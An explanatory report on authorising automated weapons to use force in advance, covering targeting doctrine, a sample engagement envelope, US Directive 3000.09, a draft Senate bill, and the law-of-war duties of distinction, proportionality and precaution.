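# Bounded pre-delegation of engagement authority to automated weapons

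## What it means to authorise force in advance

An engagement is one use of force against one target, from the decision to attack until the attack is over. Pre-delegating engagement authority means authorising engagements in advance, so that no person approves each one at the moment of firing. Armed forces do this with people as well as with machines. Before launching an automated weapon, commanders limit where and during which hours it may attack, what kind of target it may hit and how many times. They also specify which rules of engagement apply, meaning the orders on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. Together, these limits form the weapon's envelope. Within it, sensors and software determine which object the weapon strikes.

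The term "pre-delegation" is familiar from the history of nuclear command. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that President Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1959 giving top commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under specified emergency conditions. A later release from the Archive traces his first, narrower authorisations to the mid-1950s and the air defence of US territory. Those instructions went to officers, who could still hold fire when the conditions arose. An automated weapon does not have that discretion, which is why it matters so much how people write the conditions.

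### The steps of an attack

US doctrine in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) lists six steps for attacking targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. That is, a force detects something, identifies and locates it, keeps it in view, selects it for attack, attacks it and checks the result.

Finding yields only a possible target, a detection good enough to justify more sensor time. Fixing confirms what the object is, locates it accurately enough to attack, and estimates how long it will stay vulnerable. If the sensors then lose track of it, the force usually has to fix it again and may have to find it again.

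The decision to attack comes in the doctrine's "target" step. Staff check the object against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the damage to whatever is nearby, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. Under the joint doctrine, identification continues after approval and throughout the engagement, in case something happens that would change the decision.

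### Where a person decides

A human decision can come at different points in this sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the three usual arrangements. With a human "in the loop", an operator selects a target, or a specific group of targets, and the weapon attacks only what the operator selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation, and US policy calls a weapon that can work this way an autonomous weapon system. According to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the UN's group of governmental experts has agreed on similar wording, which covers lethal systems capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the person operating them.

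*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that these weapons apply force when sensor readings of something such as heat, shape or a radio signal match a stored, generalised "target profile". Saying that the weapon "selects" a target can therefore suggest more deliberation than there is. The ICRC insists that it is always a person who decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

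A commander who pre-delegates force knows less about each attack than an operator who approves attacks one by one. The operator can judge a particular radar and its surroundings, while the commander has only a description of the target to judge. As the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), users do not know the specific target or the time and place of the attack when they activate the weapon. Any judgement about nearby civilians therefore has to hold throughout the permitted area and period.

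Under supervision with a veto, a weapon can attack without approval, but a person can stop it. If the supervisor does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas under a system that requires approval it does not. According to SIPRI, the veto is useful only when the supervisor has both the time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. If either is missing, a supervised weapon acts just like an unsupervised one, so anyone who relies on a veto should ask whether the envelope would be acceptable without it.

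The hardware alone does not determine which of these arrangements applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, which can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target. A change of orders could move the same aircraft from one arrangement to another. Human crews work under comparable orders. US Air Force doctrine allows an air operations centre to pass engagement authority to aircrews, with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon.

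Machines had this kind of authority long before anyone put AI in a weapon. SIPRI calls landmines "arguably one of the oldest and crudest forms of autonomous weapons". Almost the only limits on a basic mine are its target profile (enough weight on the plate) and its location. Since nobody can supervise a mine, armies relied on fences and warning signs. These did too little to protect civilians, and in 1997 the Ottawa Treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines. Militaries also delegate authority in advance to automatic ship defences, but they set tighter limits and have a better record of restraint. Crews use these systems against incoming missiles, supervise them and can suspend fire. The ICRC finds that militaries generally use today's autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians.

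### Why armed forces delegate

The oldest reason for authorising force in advance is speed. SIPRI found that existing autonomous weapons typically fire by themselves only when the time between identifying a target and hitting it is too short for a person to decide, as when a missile is closing on a ship. This is the strongest case for pre-delegation, because a human decision would often come too late, but it is a narrow one, because the target is a projectile.

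Lost communications are a broader reason to authorise force in advance, because an operator cannot approve an attack over a dead radio link. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), draws on the war in Ukraine, where the commander of the country's drone forces describes a kill zone roughly 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. Jamming there routinely cuts the link, and automated guidance finishes the attack. The operator's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from impact. This is more limited than letting the drone pick the target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) similarly describes weapons that keep autonomy in reserve for when direct control breaks down or becomes unreliable. A force can therefore pre-delegate authority only for when the link fails, and have an operator approve attacks until then.

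Carey reports that where links survive, operators face more engagements than they can meaningfully review, and that Ukraine plans for fewer operators to supervise more aircraft. Carey argues that an operator who approves machine-generated targets every few seconds exercises no real judgement. It would be better to attach responsibility to the choices commanders can make slowly, about what the weapon's program allows and in which areas and hours.

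Carey's evidence that approval breaks down is more persuasive than the conclusion that approval cannot be the main safeguard. Carey concedes that fibre-optic drones have a link that jamming cannot cut and that quieter sectors leave time for deliberate approval. The shortage of attention is also partly the force's own doing, because a headquarters chooses how many drones to launch per operator, whereas a ship's crew cannot choose the speed of an incoming missile.

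Devitt (2023) points out that operations can also last too long for people to stay focused and well informed, and proposes an "advance control directive" modelled on advance care directives in medicine, in which patients record decisions for a time when they will be unable to make them. The analogy works well for procedure, since people can deliberate carefully in advance and have their decisions govern what happens later. It is weaker on consent, because a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body and a commander's concerns other people's.

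### A sample envelope

Suppose that a commander wants to clear air defences from a district before a raid, and expects jamming. The order might read as follows.

- Area: a square of 10 km by 10 km, with its corners at stated coordinates.
- Time: 06:00 to 10:00 on one day.
- Target class: one type of air-defence radar, here "type K", which the weapon recognises by its emissions.
- Rules of engagement: no attack that the rules loaded for the mission forbid.
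- Number: no more than two attacks in all, whether one armed drone makes both or two loitering munitions (expendable drones that circle until they find a target and destroy themselves in hitting it) make one each.
- Fallback: if any limit fails, or the weapon cannot establish that it holds, the weapon does not attack, and it breaks off an attack already under way if it still can. When its authority ends it flies to a recovery point, or destroys itself over ground that planners have checked.

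Authorising force in advance is close to existing practice. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Israeli Harpy can loiter over a region for up to nine hours, searching for emissions that match its onboard library of enemy radars.

As a logical condition, the order comes to this:

MAY FIRE = AREA and TIME and CLASS and RULES and COUNT

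The target is x kilometres east and y kilometres north of the square's south-west corner. AREA is true when x and y are both between 0 and 10. TIME is true when the attack begins no earlier than 06:00 and will be over by 10:00. CLASS is true when the emitter is a type K radar. RULES is true when no loaded rule forbids the attack. COUNT is true when n < 2, where n is the number of attacks already begun under the order.

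The clauses are joined by "and", so every one must be true, and exceeding one requirement can't make up for failing another. If the weapon has identified a type K radar with near certainty but the radar stands 300 metres outside the square, the weapon may not engage it, however valuable the target. Each clause is a hard limit that neither a planner nor an algorithm may weigh against success.

A weapon may also be unable to determine whether a clause is true. If it has lost satellite navigation, for example, it may be unable to determine which side of the line a radar is on. Under the sample order, "unknown" counts as "false", and the fallback applies. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, annotated in Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, has a similar provision. A system must terminate an engagement or obtain further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time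 and area its commanders intended. The weapon must also keep testing the condition after it begins an attack, until the last moment it can turn away.

A condition like this would give a pilot permission to use force, but the pilot could see that every clause was satisfied and still hold back because something looked wrong. For an unsupervised weapon the same condition is a trigger, since SIPRI describes such weapons as applying force when sensor data match the profile. Anything a sensible pilot would have noticed affects the outcome only if the clauses already cover it.

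### Three ways an envelope fails

A breach occurs when the weapon acts outside its envelope. For example, if jamming blocks satellite navigation, the weapon's estimate of its position may drift, and it may destroy a type K radar two kilometres beyond the square. Its software would have evaluated AREA as true when it was false. A breach also occurs if the weapon mistakes another transmitter for type K and attacks it. Both errors are possible because the clauses describe the world, but the software can test them only against its own measurements.

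An outdated limit is harder to spot, because the weapon does exactly what the order allows. At 06:00 the fields around the radar are empty. At 08:30 a column of people fleeing the fighting stops beside it to rest. All five clauses of the order still hold, so the weapon attacks. SIPRI treats the continuing validity of the user's assumptions as fundamental to whether the attack is lawful, and those assumptions can expire well within the four hours that the sample order runs. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original authority still covers searching for them one by one.

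Limits on an automated weapon can loosen because people extend them. For example, after two mornings without a radar coming on the air, staff extend the weapon's four-hour window to twelve. The next week they add a second type of radar, one that the enemy tends to park near villages. The weapon never leaves its limits, and someone with the authority to make each change has signed it. The ICRC sees a similar trend across whole arsenals, towards more types of target and more situations of use, and warns that it could erode the present restrictions. Its evidence concerns military interest and investment, and does not show that a particular headquarters loosened a particular order. Some extensions are also reasonable, since the original area may have been too small. The problem arises when staff change the limit without repeating the judgement behind it, so that they rely on a check for civilians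 that covered four hours in empty fields for twelve hours beside a village.

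## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

US policy on weapons of this kind comes mainly from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued the directive in November 2012, then revised and reissued it on 25 January 2023. It governs which weapons the department may develop and field, how they must behave when they reach a limit, and which officials have to approve them. These decisions come before a commander drafts an order like the sample one, so the directive sets no maximum area or number of hours for such an order. It is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it.

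The directive is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to combat use, whether or not they use lethal force. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, and mines, including landmines, which SIPRI counts among the oldest autonomous weapons.

### No rule that a human must be in the loop

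The US directive on autonomy in weapons defines weapons that choose their own targets and attack without a person's approval, and it sets out a procedure for authorising them. The phrase "in the loop" does not occur in it. US policy neither forbids such weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service, correcting a number of news reports, writes that the policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons.

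The directive requires "human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains this as judgment about how, when, where and why people will employ the weapon, all of which a commander can settle before launch. People probably misread the requirement because it sounds like human approval of every shot.

Noah Tan's more cautious reading, in Just Security, is that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Tan adds that no report contradicts this, but that the department has never directly confirmed it. The two accounts are compatible because officials are allowed to approve such a weapon, but nothing public shows that they have.

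### What a weapon must do at its limits

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) is the closest the directive comes to an envelope. Testing, training and doctrine must together give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or ask an operator.

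Under the sample order, authority ends at 10:00. If the weapon detects a type K radar at 09:57 and needs five minutes to reach it, it cannot finish in time, so it must break off or request operator input. If jamming has cut the link, it can only break off.

The commander sets all the figures, so a window of four hours and one of four days both satisfy the paragraph, provided that the weapon keeps to the one its commander intended. The rule therefore protects mainly against a weapon exceeding its limits, and much less against limits that have become outdated. When people fleeing the fighting stop beside the radar at 08:30, the weapon is still within the time and area its commander chose. The weapon can apply an intention only if someone has turned it into a condition that its sensors can check. This is true even if, as a lawyer might argue, the other "operational constraints" cover the case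 because no commander intended an attack beside a crowd.

The paragraph is also less strict than a hard limit. Tests can supply the confidence it requires, but no test programme can prove that a weapon will never stray. The duty to stop helps only when the weapon can detect the problem, which it cannot do if its navigation has drifted.

The 2012 version had a more specific rule on lost communications. Designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms had to ensure that, if the link degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 text no longer states this rule. The change may matter little in practice, since a weapon designed to select new targets would no longer count as semi-autonomous, but it removes an explicit instruction for the situation in which armed forces have the strongest reason to let a weapon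 act on its own.

### A type of target is not a selected target

The Department of Defense classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Under the glossary, neither a general class of target nor a specific type, such as one model of tank, qualifies. This exclusion prevents an operator from "selecting" every tank of one model in a province and calling the weapon semi-autonomous. The weapon in the sample order therefore counts as autonomous, because the commander specified only a kind of radar and left the weapon to select which radar to attack. A smaller square or a shorter time window would not change this.

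| What the operator specifies | Category |
| --- | --- |
| One radar, at a position that reconnaissance has confirmed | Semi-autonomous |
| A particular formation of tanks | Semi-autonomous |
| Any type K radar in the square | Autonomous |
| Any type K radar in the square, with an operator able to stop each attack in time | Operator-supervised autonomous |

A weapon's category depends on its intended use as well as its hardware. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker switches on and searches the area in front of it, called the "acquisition basket". The glossary classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the basket. If a crew fires the same missile into an area where it only expects a suitable target to appear, the missile makes the selection.

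The original definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced in 2012, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition has only "operator", but the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so software still cannot fill the role.

Tan's example of a tank formation that scatters before the drone swarm arrives is hard to classify under these definitions. At launch, the formation was a specific target group and the swarm was working as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes. They could then be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, more than three times the area of the square in the sample order.

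Unless something tracked each tank as it left, the swarm cannot tell the tanks the operator selected from others of the same model in the circle. One could argue that the original tanks remain selected wherever they go, but the drones would be searching for a type of target, which the glossary expressly excludes. Tan thinks that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original selection.

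The wording supports Tan. Flights, formations and flotillas stay together, which lets a weapon distinguish their members from everything else. Once the formation dissolves, the swarm should stop or obtain a new decision, as paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) provides. A brigade that wants its drones to keep searching needs a swarm that officials have approved as an autonomous weapon. The swarm could still attack the vehicles the operator chose if a reconnaissance drone had kept every tank in view and passed on their positions. Tan asks the department to clarify how tightly bounded a group must be. The directive sets neither a maximum spread for a group nor a time after which a selection expires.

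### Senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt or an earlier approval covers it. For large programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start engineering a product for production. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, which includes giving prototypes to units outside tests and exercises. A working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff supports the officials' reviews.

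| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgement | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need | Equipment, doctrine and training demonstrably allow it |
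| Time and area | The design keeps to the limits, or stops or asks | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Later changes | No separate item | Monitoring is in place for changes in environment, data and use |
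| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The directive includes the check on time and area only at the design stage. The general duty in paragraph 1.2.a still applies to the finished weapon, and a reviewer could treat compliance with these limits as part of the test results. Omitting the check after the design stage is still odd, because a design review cannot show whether the weapon as built stops at its limits.

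An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. Adding a second type of radar to the sample order would change the set of targets, which might send the weapon back to the senior officials. A longer window probably would not require a new review, because duration is not on the list. The reviewers approve a weapon and its intended use but do not see each order. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, have a separate duty to use the weapon consistently with its testing and approval.

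In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review (DefenseScoop, 2023). In August 2023 a senior official working on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had started the process and was applying the new version's standards, but that the details were classified. Six years without a case might mean that the military was restrained or that the services built only weapons that fell under the exemptions, and outsiders cannot tell which.

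Congress is better informed than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Secretary must also notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

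- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in local defence of staffed installations or crewed platforms, against attacks that are time-critical or arrive in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
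- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as a jammer does.

The weapon in the sample order fits none of these, so it would need both approvals. It searches for radars before a raid and destroys what it finds, and nobody supervises it once jamming begins.

The exemption covers only the senior review. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and stay within the limits their commanders set, and the department's acquisition rules must require someone to document why the exemption applies.

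The exemption for crewed platforms follows the argument from speed, but the one for uncrewed vehicles, which the department added in 2023, is broader. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or the target to be unoccupied, and the weapon may be protecting only another machine. The exemption covers only materiel targets, but a boat is materiel even with a crew aboard, so an uncrewed vessel defending itself could kill people under this rule.

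Supervision is the main safeguard in these cases. Under the directive's definition, operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. This incorporates SIPRI's point that a veto is worthless without the time and means to use it. The directive leaves unclear whether a weapon keeps its exemption after jamming has cut the operator off, since the exemption depends on the use the department intended.

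When a weapon does need review, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct the reviews. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver covers only the review and its approvals, so the requirements for testing, human judgement and behaviour at the limits still apply. Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress must also be notified of every waiver.

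### Testing and acceptable failure

The directive requires tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. If the software changes after the first operational tests, they must test again to confirm that safety features still work.

Some of this testing concerns the weapon's "operating states" (the conditions it can be in) and the possible moves between them. A simple munition might have states for searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Suppose an update lets it go directly from returning to attacking. The munition could now attack on its way home, after its authority to do so has ended, even though each state may work exactly as before. The directive addresses this kind of risk by stating that changes to the matrix of permitted transitions may require new operational tests of the whole system.

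The glossary defines "failure" broadly, covering coding errors and malfunctions as well as jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and unanticipated battlefield situations. Developers therefore have to plan for enemy interference, and it does not excuse an attack on the wrong target.

The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the risk does not have to be eliminated. It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Without that clarification, only a weapon that never fires would fully comply.

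Suppose one setting of the radar classifier mistakes one in 1,000 other emitters for type K and misses 40% of the real ones. A looser setting mistakes ten in 1,000 and misses 5%. The directive allows either setting if the responsible officials find the error rate acceptable. It sets no numerical limit and assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

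The limits in an order are still binding, even though designers can compromise on the risk of error. A commander can accept a small chance that the weapon misjudges its position and still forbid it to attack whenever its own estimate puts the radar outside the square.

For weapons that use AI, the directive also requires consistency with the department's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI. The Pentagon office charged in 2022 with overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, which covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Officials acknowledge that AI weapons and projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines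 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Neither finding shows that an autonomous weapon went into service without its tests, but they make it harder to assume that the department has people to enforce its written requirements.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Among other things, operators need training, an interface they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Those who authorise or use the weapon must comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Reviewers must confirm that the design allows for human judgement when the military uses the weapon as planned.

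The directive leaves open what counts as "appropriate." It does not specify how much a commander must know about an area before sending a weapon into it, how recent that knowledge must be, or how many attacks one decision may cover. It would not resolve a disagreement between two officers about whether a four-hour window over fields that planners checked at dawn is appropriate.

The US government defends this as deliberate. In a white paper from August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context, and that the right level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. There is a good case for this, because a rule strict enough for a drone hunting vehicles near a town could make a ship's missile defence useless, and loosening it to suit the ship would permit far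 too much near the town. In another paper that year, the government argued that automated targeting can also make attacks more accurate and less dangerous to civilians. Whether it does so in practice depends on the weapon and the place.

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the revised directive shows the department is serious about having policies and processes for these weapons. It still calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns the weapons raise. Those who share this view think an internal procedure cannot replace binding international rules.

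Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz had answered criticism of this kind in 2015 in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the Center for a New American Security. Scharre had led the group that drafted the original directive, and Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision. They argued that any standard should start from the control people have over existing weapons. A bomber crew in the Second World War, for example, chose its targets but had little control over what its bombs hit. Scharre and Horowitz proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, weapon and context to judge that an attack is lawful. Their proposal also requires the weapon to be well tested and its operators properly trained.

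This is a strong reply to the demand that someone approve every strike, a test that many accepted weapons would also fail. The condition about information even counts somewhat against the sample order, since by 09:30 the commander may know very little about who is near the radar. The reply is much weaker on accountability, because officials decide in private what is appropriate and publish no reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the flexible standard still constrains anything. Officials could keep the level of judgement flexible and still publish the minimum questions that every review must answer.

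### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive is due for an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to issue one within 90 days and to review the directive every year. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September.

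It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Its official list of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August, three weeks before the deadline. No announcement or news report of a new version had been found as of early December. The department may be late, or it may have issued the update without publicising it. Until a new text appears, outsiders can assess weapons only against the 2023 version and cannot say what the revision changes.

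Under the memorandum, the update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The same policy requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. This requirement is hard to apply to a munition whose communications link is jammed. Such a weapon does not meet it if people must be able to take corrective action during the flight, but almost any weapon does if correcting the software before the next mission is enough.

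The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or prevent its use. A supplier therefore could not keep a technical means of enforcing its own limits on the system's use against the government's wishes. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had clashed in February over the use of the company's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security.

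CSIS wants the revision to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and assigns them to drones. Under the existing text, if software chooses a target and a drone attacks it, no operator has selected that target, because an operator must be a person. The drone and the software together therefore already meet the definition. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so reviewers might never examine a targeting program that the military buys separately.

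### The Senate committee's text

Congress may put parts of the policy into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This addition matches a provision that Senator Mark Kelly put into the bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe the provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

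The committee's text makes the standard more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a means of intervening or ending an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would make the existing review a statutory duty, create a repository for failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not oppose autonomous weapons in general, and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

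The effect on authority granted in advance would depend largely on how lawyers read the clauses on supervision and manual control. If a weapon only needs to have these functions, the one in the sample order could comply by carrying a radio that works until jamming starts. If the functions must work during the attack, the order would be unlawful in the conditions for which the commander wrote it. Keeping records would also be difficult, because a loitering munition destroys its memory when it hits the target and would have to transmit its records beforehand, through the same jamming.

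A statute would also be harder to loosen than a directive, since the department could not drop the review by rewriting its own policy. Enforcement is less certain, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that weapons perform as expected against adaptive enemies, and the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

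The committee's approval in June is the latest publicly confirmed stage. To become law, the provisions must pass the full Senate, survive negotiations with the House of Representatives and receive the president's signature.

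## The law of war and proposed international limits

US policy allows a commander to exercise all the required judgement before launch. It is less clear whether that satisfies the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which binds armed forces whatever their internal policy. Apart from its rules on mines, this law does not mention autonomous weapons, but the ICRC points out that its general rules apply to them as to any other weapon.

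Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, India and Israel have not joined it, but the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still bind them as customary law. Governments disagree about the details.

### Three duties in an attack

Distinction means that attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A type K radar qualifies by nature because its only function is air defence. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the contrasting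 example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states discuss autonomous weapons.) The bus qualifies only by use, and stops qualifying when that use ends.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law provides no formula for weighing one against the other. Because the rule compares forecasts, a commander who forecast carefully but turned out to be wrong has not broken it.

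Article 57 sets out the duty of precaution. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. After the decision, paragraph 2(b) still requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty to cancel or suspend is the hardest to meet when force is authorised in advance.

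### Judging an attack before the facts exist

Supporters of judgement in advance can point out that the law already works with forecasts. Many states declared on joining the protocol that they would judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A cruise missile that flies 800 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour strikes on the basis of information that is an hour old, and that delay alone does not make the strike unlawful. A narrow envelope also makes the forecast manageable, because each limit rules out some possible strikes. With enough limits, planners can examine every place in the square where a type K radar could park.

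The ICRC accepts that commanders can judge the legality of strikes in advance, but only if they ensure that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for every relevant change they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks people can do this only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

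This condition is much stricter than requiring the mission to be acceptable on average. Suppose the radar is equally likely to be at any of ten sites. Nine are in empty fields, and the tenth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill about 20 civilians. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.1 × 20 = 2. A commander might reasonably accept two deaths, but not 20, to remove a radar that threatens a whole raid. The launch is then lawful if judged on the average, but under the ICRC's condition it is unlawful until planners exclude the tenth site from the square, giving up the one-in-ten chance that the radar is there.

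Opponents reply that planners cannot check some facts in advance. A soldier who surrenders at 08:00 becomes protected from attack, but planners checking at 06:00 could not have observed the surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the law of war, partly because wounded and surrendering fighters are protected.

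The military advantage can also change. If headquarters calls off the raid at 07:00, destroying the radar at 09:00 gains much less, and civilian harm that the raid might have justified can become excessive. The sample order has no clause about the raid. A commander could send a recall signal, but jamming may block it.

The duty to cancel is harder still to carry out in advance. Article 57 leaves open who must notice that something has changed. On a permissive reading, the duty arises only if someone notices and can still act, so a crew whose shell is already in the air has no such duty. On a stricter reading, attackers must also preserve their ability to notice, as far as feasible, because the same article requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

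The permissive reading makes sense for a shell, which lands before much can change. It is much less convincing for a four-hour search, because the commander chose the four hours. A commander who sends a weapon that nobody can recall, when a shorter window or a reconnaissance flight at 08:00 was feasible, has made a choice of method that article 57 covers. Judgement before launch can therefore satisfy the law for a target that is military by nature, in a place that civilians cannot reach before the weapon strikes. If a planner finds no people within five kilometres of a site, someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour could still reach it in about an hour, and a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could reach it in five minutes.

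### What counts as one attack

Much of this dispute depends on how much fighting a single judgement may cover. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or ...". It sets no maximum duration or number of targets, so a lawyer could treat everything the weapon does under the sample order as one attack, or treat each strike as a separate one.

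| | The mission is one attack | Each strike is an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Up to four hours | A few minutes, at most twice |
| Civilian harm to weigh | 2 expected deaths, averaged over ten sites | 20 deaths if the radar is beside the flats |
| Advantage to weigh | A district cleared for the raid | One radar destroyed |
| Duty to cancel or suspend | From launch until 10:00 | From the selection of a radar until impact |

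State practice gives some support to treating the mission as one attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the advantage to weigh is that of the whole attack, not of isolated parts of it. Several allies made similar declarations. They had in mind operations such as an air raid with many aircraft. But the protocol prohibits attackers from bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town or a similar concentration of civilians as if they were one.

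The broad reading of "attack" has no obvious limit. If four hours over 100 square kilometres can be one attack, so can a month over a province, and a single judgement on the first morning would then cover all of it. Supporters of this reading also tend to overlook the duty it places on commanders. A commander who treats four hours as one attack in order to average the harm has a duty to cancel that lasts all four hours, and can't fulfil it if the link is jammed.

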